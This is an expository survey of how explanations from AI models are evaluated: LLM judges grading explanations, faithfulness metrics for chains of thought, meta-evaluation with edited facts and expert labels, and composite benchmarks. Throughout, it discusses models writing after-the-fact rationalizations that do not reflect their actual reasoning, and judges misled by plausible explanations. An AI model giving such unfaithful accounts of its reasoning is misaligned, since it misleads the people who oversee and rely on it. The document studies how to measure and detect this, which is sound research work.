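The main analysis covers the 9,988 sets of grades for explanations that consisted only of text.

| Quality | What the judge had to grade | Mean grade (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Simplicity | How intuitive it is to understand | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
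| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps the reader take the right next step | 2.89 |

The judge gave the explanations good grades for being easy to follow but poor grades for showing how the model works or helping with a decision. Clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues attribute to overlap between the three. The three questions are nearly the same, so averaging all eight grades would count ease of understanding three times. The judge also gives all eight grades in one reply, which may make them more alike than if it graded each quality separately.

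GPT-5.4 graded each explanation in four roles: developer, data scientist, manager and end user. It generally gave the lowest grades as an end user. Its simplicity grades in that role were on average 1.84 points lower than those it gave as a developer. Ordinary users might plausibly react this way, but the comparison with real people averaged the four roles together, so it didn't test this.

### Agreement with people

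Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared people's grades with a language model's on four text explanations of predictions about one telecom customer. People and the model graded each explanation on eight qualities, which gave 32 average grades from people and 32 from the model. The correlation between the two sets was 0.693.

Much of this high correlation could come from differences between the qualities. If people and the model both rate every explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from a perfect 1 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where the model's ranking was almost the reverse of people's. Each figure is based on only four explanations, and two random rankings of four things will match perfectly one time in 24. The study therefore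 can't show whether the judge would pick the explanation people prefer, which is what most researchers would want a judge to do.

The grades also depend on which model is the judge. The researchers gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 and reported what they called broadly similar patterns. For faithfulness, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.418 to 0.707. But for interpretability, GPT-5.4's grades correlated fairly well with Claude's (0.673) and barely with Mistral's (0.183), while Claude's and Mistral's were uncorrelated (−0.015).

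An earlier comparison gave less encouraging results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, used a small program that sorts iris flowers into two species by four measurements. GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people rated two kinds of explanation, highlight scores from LIME and examples of similar flowers, as well as having no explanation. They rated each for understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust.

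Like the people, both models gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation. Their ratings of how well they understood the two real explanations didn't differ significantly from people's. On the other four qualities, the Mistral model rated LIME differently from people, and GPT-4o rated the examples differently. Wang and colleagues concluded that LLM judges were "not yet sufficiently developed to replace human judges". Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

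The researchers ran each model 38 times to match the 38 people, but GPT-4o's ratings barely changed from run to run, while people's ratings varied a lot. Running one model many times is closer to asking one person repeatedly than to asking many people, and it doesn't show how much real readers would disagree.

Miyaji and Corrêa, in *Enhancing ML Explainability with Multi-Agent LLMs*, report a correlation of over 80% between an LLM judge and people. Agreement seems to depend on the explanations, the qualities being graded and the model, so high agreement in one study is little reason to skip checking the judge against people in the next.

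### What the grades respond to

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the process affect the grades. They trained four programs to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, then had three language models write 660 explanations of the forecasts for ordinary readers. For some explanations, the language model received scores from LIME or from SHAP, another method that estimates how far each input pushed the forecast up or down. For others, it received the forecast and the inputs without these scores.

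GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded the explanations from 1 to 5 with a method called G-Eval, which uses the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade:

score = Σ i × P(i)

Here P(i) is the probability of grade i. A judge that gives a probability of 0.7 to a grade of 4 and 0.3 to a grade of 5 produces a score of 4.3. Fractional scores separate explanations that would all get a 4 if the judge gave only whole numbers.

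Grades depended most on which model wrote the explanation. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and those of a small Llama model 3.90. On relevance to experts, the writer accounted for about 50% of the variation in grades, while the LIME or SHAP scores accounted for about 2%. The LIME or SHAP scores made no significant difference on the other three criteria. Explanations averaged 4.28 with either kind of score and 4.24 without any.

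A writer without LIME or SHAP scores had no direct information about which inputs drove the forecast. It had to guess from the inputs and from general knowledge, such as that people use more electricity in winter, yet its explanations got almost the same grades. Even on accuracy, which the rubric defines as faithfulness to the LIME or SHAP scores, its explanations averaged 4.49, compared with 4.57 for those written with LIME scores and 4.53 for those written with SHAP scores. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the writers accurately reported whatever information they had. If so, a high accuracy grade doesn't show that an explanation contains the real reasons for a forecast.

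The ranking of writers may be biased because DeepSeek-R1, which came first, was also one of the two judges. LLM judges often give higher grades to text from their own family of models, and the other judge, GPT-4, is in the same family as GPT-4o. The researchers averaged the two judges' grades to reduce this bias. Averaging would cancel the bias between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o only if both judges favoured their own families equally, and it wouldn't help Llama, since neither judge was from its family. The researchers also limited explanations to 200 words because LLM judges tend to give higher grades to longer text, but the limit doesn't show how strong that tendency is for explanations. No people rated the explanations, so the study can't show whether readers would have ranked the writers the same way.

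In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge whether answers to questions about images were right, with and without an explanation attached. Adding an ordinary, sensible-sounding explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected by about 13 percentage points on average, although two judges rejected more. These judges could have checked the answers against the images, but a model judging whether an explanation is faithful usually has nothing comparable to check.

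### Why a faithfulness grade is a guess

Like the cardiologist, an LLM judge can grade the plausibility of the chest-pain explanation for the 71-year-old's diagnosis but can only guess at its faithfulness, because nothing in the judge's prompt shows whether the diagnosis depended on his age.

XAI-Arena's results suggest that such a guess may rest on the reputation of the method that produced the explanation. The prompts name the method, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness grades. SHAP explanations scored 2.23 points higher than LIME explanations, and GPT-5.4 has presumably learned from its training text that researchers often regard SHAP as the more rigorous method. Adding a chart to the text also raised the faithfulness grades, as it did the other seven, although a chart doesn't make an explanation more faithful.

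Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the grades for SHAP and LIME explanations with the results of a removal test. The correlation was weakly negative (−0.127), but explanations with higher grades should have done better on the test if the two measured the same thing.

The grades did correlate strongly (up to 0.749) with stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But the judge was given only one explanation at a time, so it couldn't have measured stability. The researchers point out that SHAP's explanations were generally more stable and got higher grades than LIME's, which may explain part of the correlation.

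A better judge wouldn't remove this limit, because the missing information isn't in the text. A researcher could add it by changing the patient's age, running the model again and putting the result in the judge's prompt. But then the second run would test faithfulness, and the judge would only read the result.

LLM judges are better suited to questions that the text itself can answer. In a hint test, for example, a judge decides whether a model's written reasoning admits that a hint influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compares two judges with human labels on this task. GPT-4o matched the labels 87% of the time, and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, matched them 80% of the time. The smaller model was much less reliable than its 80% suggests, because only 36% of the passages it classed as admissions were admissions. But researchers could find these errors by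 reading the passages, which they can't do for a wrong faithfulness grade.

### Predicting behaviour instead

A language model can also take the reader's place in a simulatability test. It uses the explanation to predict what the explained model will do, rather than grading the explanation, and researchers compare its predictions with what the explained model actually does. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures faithfulness this way.

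Yang and colleagues present prediction tests as a way to score explanations in ordinary language without a known right answer. The score still depends on how strong the predictor is, but each prediction is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of the explanation.

Grading explanations and testing whether they improve predictions can give very different results. In the iris study, GPT-4o rated having explanations far above having none, but they made no significant difference to how often it named the right species. People's accuracy did depend on whether they had an explanation.

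Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), the team that graded the electricity explanations, examined this difference in a follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness*. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write explanations in the way that had earned high grades. The same two models then read the explanations and did tasks with known answers.

In the task closest to a simulatability test, the researchers changed the three inputs that had most affected a forecast and asked the readers to predict whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. The readers were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP scores alone and 57.9% of the time when they also had the written explanation. That gain could easily be due to chance, but 60 weeks of data are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

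In another task, the readers estimated how far each forecast was from the household's real electricity use. Some readers got the wrong explanation, one written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and none of the differences was significant. The readers' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

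In one task, the explanations made readers worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts. The researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, showing low use in cold weeks and high use in warm ones, so the forecasts became unreliable. Readers recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The writers had described the SHAP scores for the false figures as if nothing were wrong, which made readers more likely to accept the forecasts. The readers in all these tasks were language models, so people might react differently.

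## Do the measures agree with one another, and who checks them?

To check a faithfulness metric, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. They don't know this for ordinary explanations, so *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) treats all existing metrics for chains of thought as proxies. Most meta-evaluation, the testing of metrics themselves, instead relies on cases that researchers build with known answers.

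### Pairs with a known winner

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed judging a metric by its diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. They worked with highlights, where random scores can serve as the less faithful explanation. Zhao and Aletras tested soft masking in the same way.

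Random words can't play that role for explanations written in sentences, because gibberish isn't an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this problem by editing the facts a model has learned. For the question of whether Paris is the capital of France, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

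They run a metric on one copy with both explanations, repeat this for many questions, and calculate

causal diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

In the main experiments, they edited a fact by putting the false version in the model's prompt. They generated the explanations separately, instead of asking the edited models for them, so that each pair would bring out the edited fact. Besides fact-checking, they used analogies, multi-step questions and counting. In one counting question, the model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An edited copy that classes a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture still answers two.

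The table gives results from the paper's February 2025 version for the metrics that test a chain of thought. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 75% / 42% | 50% / 30% | 47% / 29% | 49% / 47% |
| Replacing it with dots | 82% / 28% | 55% / 55% | 43% / 27% | 52% / 47% |
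| Adding mistakes | 49% / 41% | 58% / 60% | 58% / 42% | 44% / 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 56% / 56% | 56% / 51% | 61% / 58% | 51% / 54% |
| CC-SHAP | 56% / 60% | 32% / 94% | 54% / 51% | 49% / 54% |

Paraphrasing scored above the 50% expected by chance in all eight comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and its best score was 61%. No metric significantly beat 50% on multi-step questions, which are closest to the reasoning that people most want explained.

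Two metrics for explanations written after the answer did far worse. Simulatability picked the faithful explanation in at most 8% of pairs, and the word-insertion test never did. These low results probably reflect ties rather than higher scores for the unfaithful explanation. Both metrics give coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair will often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Coarse scoring also had a large effect on the test that replaces reasoning with dots. On Qwen's fact-checking questions, that test scored 0.8% when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 82% when it recorded how far the answer's probability moved.

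The answer key was sometimes doubtful. If an edit has worked, the faithful explanation should be less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava found that this held for nearly all the fact-checking examples but fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because the model had learned the real capitals too well for the edit to override them. CC-SHAP's 94% on analogies is therefore not good evidence that it works, and its 32% doesn't clearly show that it fails.

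The fact-checking results are harder to excuse because the edits worked there. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time on Qwen but 28% on Gemma. A researcher who validated the test on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would usually have preferred the wrong explanation. The metrics showed no consistent improvement on larger versions of Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters.

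### Labels from experts

Instead of building cases, researchers can have experts read and label real chains of thought, as in *FaithCoT-Bench*, a collection presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics with the FaithCoT-Bench labels, which cover 1,304 chains from four models.

One of these metrics removes the reasoning steps one at a time and averages how much the answer's probability changes. If removing each of three steps changes it by 0.1, 0.4 and 0, the score is about 0.17. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues report AUROC, which here is the share of pairs, each with one faithful and one unfaithful chain, that a metric ranks correctly. Random guessing would get 0.5. The step-removal metric got 0.349, which means it ranked about two-thirds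 of the pairs incorrectly.

They suggest this happens because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its answer hardly changes. Reasoning written to justify an answer may be tied more closely to that answer, so removing a step affects the answer more. Among chains that ended in a correct answer, those that experts labelled faithful scored 0.230 on average, and those labelled as after-the-fact justifications scored 0.405.

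None of the purpose-built metrics beat the crude rule of calling the reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong, which scored 0.696. The rule works because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. When Angdembay and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than guessing. An LLM judge beat the rule, scoring 0.782 overall, but it too was weaker on wrong answers (0.679) than on correct ones (0.830).

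The experts' labels are a questionable standard, though, because the experts couldn't see the model's computation. They may have marked reasoning as unfaithful partly because it was muddled, and muddled reasoning often leads to wrong answers. The judge read the same text, so it could have scored high only because it flags the reasoning that looked unfaithful to the experts.

The step-removal result has better support. It also came out backwards on chains where a planted hint had changed the answer, and the labels for those chains didn't depend on anyone's reading of them. Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also got below-chance results for related metrics, on cases built to have a known answer.

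A check of the expert labels found that their documentation had two pairs of codes the wrong way round, so anyone who relied on it would have mistaken chains with correct answers for chains with wrong ones. The labels themselves were sound, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

### Do constructed cases resemble real ones?

Passing a test on edited facts shows only that a metric works on that kind of case. In the Paris example, the reason is a single fact that fits in a short sentence, and the researchers know it because they put it there. A diagnosis may depend on age, blood pressure and some pattern in the wording of the record together. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework depends heavily on whether an edit succeeds and carries over into the model's other reasoning.

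Angdembay and colleagues tested whether rationalizations that models write on instruction resemble reasoning that experts label unfaithful. They instructed seven models to choose an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards, then trained simple classifiers to recognize such reasoning from the models' activations. These classifiers did not help identify the reasoning that experts had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on cases where a hint had silently changed the answer did help, but only for some models and sources of data. Rationalizing on instruction is apparently different from rationalizing unprompted, so a metric validated on the first may miss the second.

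### Training toward one metric and scoring on the rest

If two metrics measure the same thing, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework called FaithMATE to test this. The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic.

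For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought from a model and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they scored the trained model on all the metrics and subtracted the original model's scores.

Four of the six metrics alter the text of the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with dots. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the reasoning. The sixth alters the model's weights to erase what each step relies on, then measures the share of steps for which the answer changes. Scoring a chain takes about 0.04 seconds by cutting it short, five minutes with CC-SHAP, and 20 minutes with the erasure test. Because CC-SHAP is slow, the team used it only for scoring, not as a training target.

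Each case in the table combines a model, a set of questions, a training method and a pair of metrics. The table leaves out CC-SHAP so that the rows cover the same text tests.

| Trained toward | Scored on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| One text test | The other text tests | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One text test | The erasure test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| The erasure test | The text tests | 36 of 44 (82%) |

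Gains on one text test did not carry over to a similar test about a third of the time, but gains on the erasure test carried over more widely. Sun and colleagues conclude that the text tests measure different aspects of faithfulness, and that erasure is the more reliable target for developers seeking broad improvement.

The second conclusion is weaker than the first. The figure of 36 out of 44 excludes Llama trained by imitation on the logic questions, which the team dropped because it did exceptionally badly. All four text scores fell in that run, so including it gives 36 out of 48, or 75%. The team kept the corresponding runs in the rows for models trained toward text tests. The average gains were also small. On the science questions, training toward erasure raised the text scores by 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1, while training toward paraphrasing or dots raised the other text scores by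 about 0.013.

The clearest conflict was between the adding-mistakes test and the paraphrasing test. Training toward the first lowered the score on the second in eight of 12 cases. A model does well on the first if its answer changes when someone adds mistakes to its reasoning, and on the second if its answer stays the same when someone rewords that reasoning. A model whose answers become generally more sensitive to the text will therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second, whether or not its reasoning has become a better explanation of its answers.

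In one of the science questions, Qwen had to choose which brakes would stop a car quickest, and dry brake pads were not an option. Before training, it argued for dry pads but chose wet ones. After training, it argued that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction, and again chose wet ones. Its score on the test that cuts the reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new argument is false but fits the answer, and it could still be faithful if it is the reason the model chose wet pads. The score doesn't show whether it is, or whether the model only learned to write an argument that matched its choice.

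Several scores may also rise together for a reason other than greater faithfulness. Every trained model became more accurate on the science questions, by about six to eight percentage points on average, so some of the joint gains may come from tidier reasoning in general. Training other copies on randomly chosen chains would help separate this effect from gains in faithfulness. Sun and colleagues claim to show only how far the six metrics move together, not that any of them is valid.

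### Two verdicts on the same explanation

Metrics also conflict when nobody has trained the model to score well on them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, published in August 2026, Dhaini and colleagues apply two metrics to the same self-explanations. One is the test described earlier, which rewrites an explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model switches. The other averages three checks, one of which is nearly the same rewriting test. Despite this overlap, the two metrics gave opposite results on about half of the explanations.

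Some of the disagreement comes from how they compared the metrics. The second metric gives a score between 0 and 1, so they called the top quarter of explanations in each dataset faithful and the rest unfaithful. If the rewriting test passed 75% of the explanations, the two metrics would have to disagree on at least half of them, even if both ranked the explanations in the same order. A correlation between the scores would be more informative than the rate of disagreement.

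The choice of metric still had practical consequences. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to pick six worked examples for a model's prompt. On school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B got 48.7% right with randomly chosen examples, 43.0% with those that the averaged metric rated most faithful, and 8.2% with those that the rewriting test rated most faithful. The questions in the examples changed along with the explanations, so the explanations may not account for the whole drop. But a developer who tried only one metric would not have known that the other led to such different results.

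The conflict between hint tests and the other tests is easier to explain, because reasoning can omit a hint and still contain a real reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took chains that had failed a hint test and ran two other tests on them, the erasure test and the test that replaces reasoning with dots. With Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the erasure test could score passed it, for every task and type of hint. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on the dots test and relatively badly on erasure, while the Llama models tended to show the reverse, so a ranking of these models by faithfulness would depend on the test.

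### Is disagreement a fault?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that researchers should expect metrics to disagree. They consider only explanations that consist of highlights or selected words. In their view, people broadly agree that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but highlighting a word leaves the claim unstated. The highlight could mean that the answer depends on the word, or that the word is enough to produce the answer.

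Take the review "Not bad, and I left happy", which a model gives a 0.80 probability of being positive. The figures are invented:

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "happy" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The two metrics favour different words, but neither is wrong. Comprehensiveness, which should be high, is highest for "Not" because removing that word damages the prediction most. Sufficiency, which should be low, is lowest for "happy" because that word alone is nearly enough to produce the prediction.

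Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such metrics in a common form and found that they differ in three choices: what the explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on what the explanation is for, and they test this idea on credit refusals. American lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the guidance, a lender may find the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Someone who has moved house three times in two years might fall furthest behind those who only just passed on stability of address, but furthest behind all applicants on income, and each reason would be accurate for its own comparison.

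Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that instead uses a single approved profile for comparison. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support some of the choices in that procedure and leave others open. Even a well-defined use may therefore leave more than one metric to choose from.

Their argument explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict, but differing definitions don't account for every bad result. If a model has been made to answer that Berlin is the capital of France, an explanation that cites London is wrong under any sensible definition of "faithful". One test, using a single definition, picked the right explanation 82% of the time on Qwen and 28% on Gemma, so some metrics disagree because they don't work on a particular model, rather than because they measure different things.

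Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between metrics as measurement uncertainty and reporting it. That is sensible when two metrics are meant to test the same claim. If they test different claims, it is better to report each result separately and state the claim it tests, because averaging them or quoting the spread would blur two findings. For example, "The model's reasoning is 80% faithful" could mean that 80% of its chains of thought mention a planted hint, or that cutting them short changes 80% of its answers. Readers can't compare either figure with another model's 60% unless they know that both models were given the same test and that it works on both.

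## Why is there no standard metric?

Explanations have no standard metric, even though researchers have proposed hundreds. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 papers that introduced a new metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, not counting studies with people, and *Unifying VXAI* sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work.

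Few of the groups have many papers. Half have five or fewer, and eight have only one. The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with an answer assumed to be right, often a set of words or image regions that people marked. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that comparing explanations with people's marks tends to measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. A researcher whose method scores 0.6 can often say only that it did better than random highlights.

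Reviewers don't agree on which qualities to measure either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve. Six concern an explanation's content: whether it is faithful, how much of the model's behaviour it covers, whether identical inputs get identical explanations, whether similar inputs get similar ones, whether it answers "why not?" questions, and whether it uses concepts that people understand. Three concern its presentation: its length, its format, and whether it states how certain it is. The last three concern the user: whether the explanation suits their needs, fits what they already know, and lets them influence it.

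Dembinsky and colleagues use seven qualities instead, and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) uses six. Only faithfulness, brevity and stability under small changes appear in some form on all three lists.

### Combining several qualities into one score

Some researchers have tried to build a common benchmark anyway. *BELL* (Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on mathematics problems, using prompts that encourage step-by-step reasoning. It scored each response for coherence, certainty and similarity to a reference response, averaged the three scores, and adjusted the result for hallucination. GPT-4 scored highest, with 87.78 out of 100, and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored lowest, with 76.55.

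BELL doesn't test faithfulness. The formula for its similarity score only compares one text with another, although the abstract describes the score as a comparison with the model's internal reasoning. The claim that a 71-year-old's chest pain pointed to heart disease could do well on all three measures, since it is coherent, confident and close to the reason a textbook would give. The reference responses also appear to come from a collection written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 may have come first partly because the benchmark compared it with itself.

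Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, do include faithfulness. They tested six small models on two sets of medical questions and combined a plausibility score, P, with a faithfulness score, F:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't fully make up for unfaithful explanations by writing plausible ones. Half of the plausibility score is agreement with an explanation written by an expert. The other half is consistency, or how little that agreement varies when the model answers again or reads a reworded question. For faithfulness, the paper describes three tests:

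- Another model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model decides whether the explanation answers them.
- Another model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the researchers check whether the tested model switches.
- The tested model names five keywords it needs, and the researchers delete them and check whether it now answers "unknown".

The keyword test could show that the chest-pain explanation is not true of the model. The model would score lower if it named "chest pain" as a keyword but gave the same diagnosis when the phrase was removed. The question-writing test couldn't show this, because questions about an explanation can be answered from its text whether or not it is true of the model.

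LExT's published results have two problems that a reader who saw only the final scores would miss. First, every model scored at least 0.96 for consistency on both datasets, because the score is based on the variance of numbers between 0 and 1, which is always small. This raised all the plausibility scores, which are averages that include consistency. Meditron, a medical model that tended to produce dialogue instead of answering the question, scored only 0.33 for agreement with experts on one dataset but 0.66 for plausibility. Second, 11 of the 12 published faithfulness scores match the average of only two of the three tests, without the question-writing test.

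The formula also treats plausibility and faithfulness as interchangeable. Suppose "because he is 71" scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility, while the chest-pain explanation scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both get a LExT score of 0.45, although a doctor would see the model's poor reasoning in the first and be misled by the second.

LExT doesn't measure whether an explanation helps anyone, and it works only where experts have written explanations to compare with. Its scores also varied a lot between two datasets. A version of Google's Gemma scored 0.69 on one and 0.36 on the other.

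### The case against a single ranking

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) argues that no single score should decide which system explains itself best. It studies HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for older systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and mark the sentences that support each answer. HotpotQA ranks systems by a score that combines how well the answer matches the right one and how well the marked sentences match those that people chose.

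The researchers showed each of 75 people the output of a single system, which was either one of ten of these systems or one of five artificial ones made from the answer key. Among the ten real systems, S2G-large ranked fourth on the official score, third for usability, and last on a measure of whether the marked sentences contained the answer.

People's ratings also conflicted with the dataset's answer key for explanations. When all the answers were correct, people rated them slightly more usable when shown with every sentence from ten Wikipedia articles than with only the sentences in the key. Only five people rated each system, so this small difference could be chance. The larger disagreements between rankings are better evidence that one score can't replace the others.

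Schuff and colleagues propose reporting several scores without averaging them. Their leaderboard puts a system in first place unless another system does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for clarity, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.4 and 0.7. A and B share first place because neither beats the other on both scores, and C comes below them because B beats it on both.

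Reporting several scores separately avoids having to weigh clarity against faithfulness, but it may not help anyone choose a system. When Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 systems by people's ratings, eight tied for first place. One of the eight was an artificial system that marked the right sentences but gave random answers. The researchers acknowledge that a leaderboard with too many scores can put every system in first place.

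### Why accuracy was easier to standardise

An exam question has the same right answer for every model, so anyone with the answer key can test and compare models without knowing how they work. This let researchers build shared accuracy benchmarks.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model that gave it. If one model diagnosed heart disease from the patient's age and another from his chest pain, "I relied on his age" is true of the first and false of the second. Researchers would therefore have to work out a separate answer key for each model, and redo it whenever the developer changed the model. They can build cases in which they know the reason for an answer, but the experiments with edited facts about capital cities showed that a metric can pass such a test on one model and fail it on another.

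On the HotpotQA leaderboard, automated scores matched human judgement better for answers than for explanations. Schuff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which automated scores and human ratings rose and fell together. The automated scores for answers formed a clear group with people's judgements of whether the answers were correct. No automated score for explanations matched a particular human rating in this way, and the official ranking score didn't group with any human rating. The automated scores for explanations did poorly even though the human ratings covered only what people could see, such as whether an explanation seemed helpful, and not faithfulness, which is harder to measure.

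Many useful tasks have answers that researchers can check, which gave accuracy benchmarks a starting point that faithfulness lacks. Accuracy is harder to measure for tasks such as writing a summary or a business plan, which have no single right answer, and researchers disagree about how to grade them.

### Different explanations, readers and aims

Explanations can be highlighted words, a paragraph or a label for a neuron, and these forms need different tests. A removal test, for example, works only if the explanation marks words to remove. Dembinsky and colleagues found 41 groups of metrics. Of these, 25 suit highlight explanations, but researchers had applied only two to explanations in ordinary language. The team thinks another 15 could be adapted. For example, one test replaces a model's weights with random numbers and checks whether its explanations change, as they should if they depend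 on what the model has learned. But self-explanations would pass this test too easily, because a language model with random weights would write gibberish.

The current figure is probably higher than two. The team finished its database search in January 2025 and found most of the papers through the references in older papers, which would tend to miss recent work on language models. But Seth and Sankarapu also say the field concentrated on images and tables and turned to language only later.

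Readers also differ. Schuff and colleagues warn that a metric checked with high-school students may not work for computer scientists. A standard would therefore have to specify which readers it applies to, as well as the calculation.

Some qualities also conflict. Nauta and colleagues want an explanation to be both complete and compact, but adding detail makes it longer. A single score would have to specify how much extra completeness justifies another sentence. Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreed way to combine metrics, and a weighting that suited a developer probably wouldn't suit a patient.

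These differences explain why one metric can't cover every kind of explanation, but not why researchers have no agreed metric even for a narrow question, such as whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. The lack of an answer key better explains that, because without one researchers can't easily show that their metric is better than a rival.

### Access, cost and training

Companies keep the weights of most commercial models private, so outsiders can't run tests that alter them, such as the erasure test. Ahmed and colleagues give this lack of access as a reason for studying the text that models write instead of their internal activity. A standard that anyone could apply to every model would also have to rely on that text, so it would measure self-consistency, which isn't enough to establish faithfulness.

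Studies with people could provide a common reference for utility, but they are slow and expensive. Nauta and colleagues collect other objections from earlier work, including that results from user studies are rarely comparable and that people favour simple explanations close to what they expected, which penalises methods that describe the model more accurately. Small changes in an explanation method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than volunteers could read. Researchers therefore use automated metrics for most comparisons, often without results from people to check them against.

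A metric can also stop working once people try to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of methods that explain a decision by searching for a small change to the input that would have reversed it. If a bank refuses a loan, such a method might find that £50 more in monthly income would have been enough. Researchers who score the method by how small its changes are will get a good result, because it was designed to make them small, but they will learn little about whether the explanation helps the applicant.

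Schuff and colleagues looked for the same effect on HotpotQA. They compared the official score with people's ratings among systems submitted within 12 months of one another. Over time, the correlation fell from moderately positive to negative, as Goodhart's law predicts. But they had ratings for only ten real systems, so each 12-month period contained few of them and the trend could be partly chance.

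Accuracy scores also become less useful when developers train toward a benchmark. The usual remedy is to write new questions with known answers and keep them secret. This is much harder for tests of faithfulness, because each new case needs evidence about why a particular model gave its answer.

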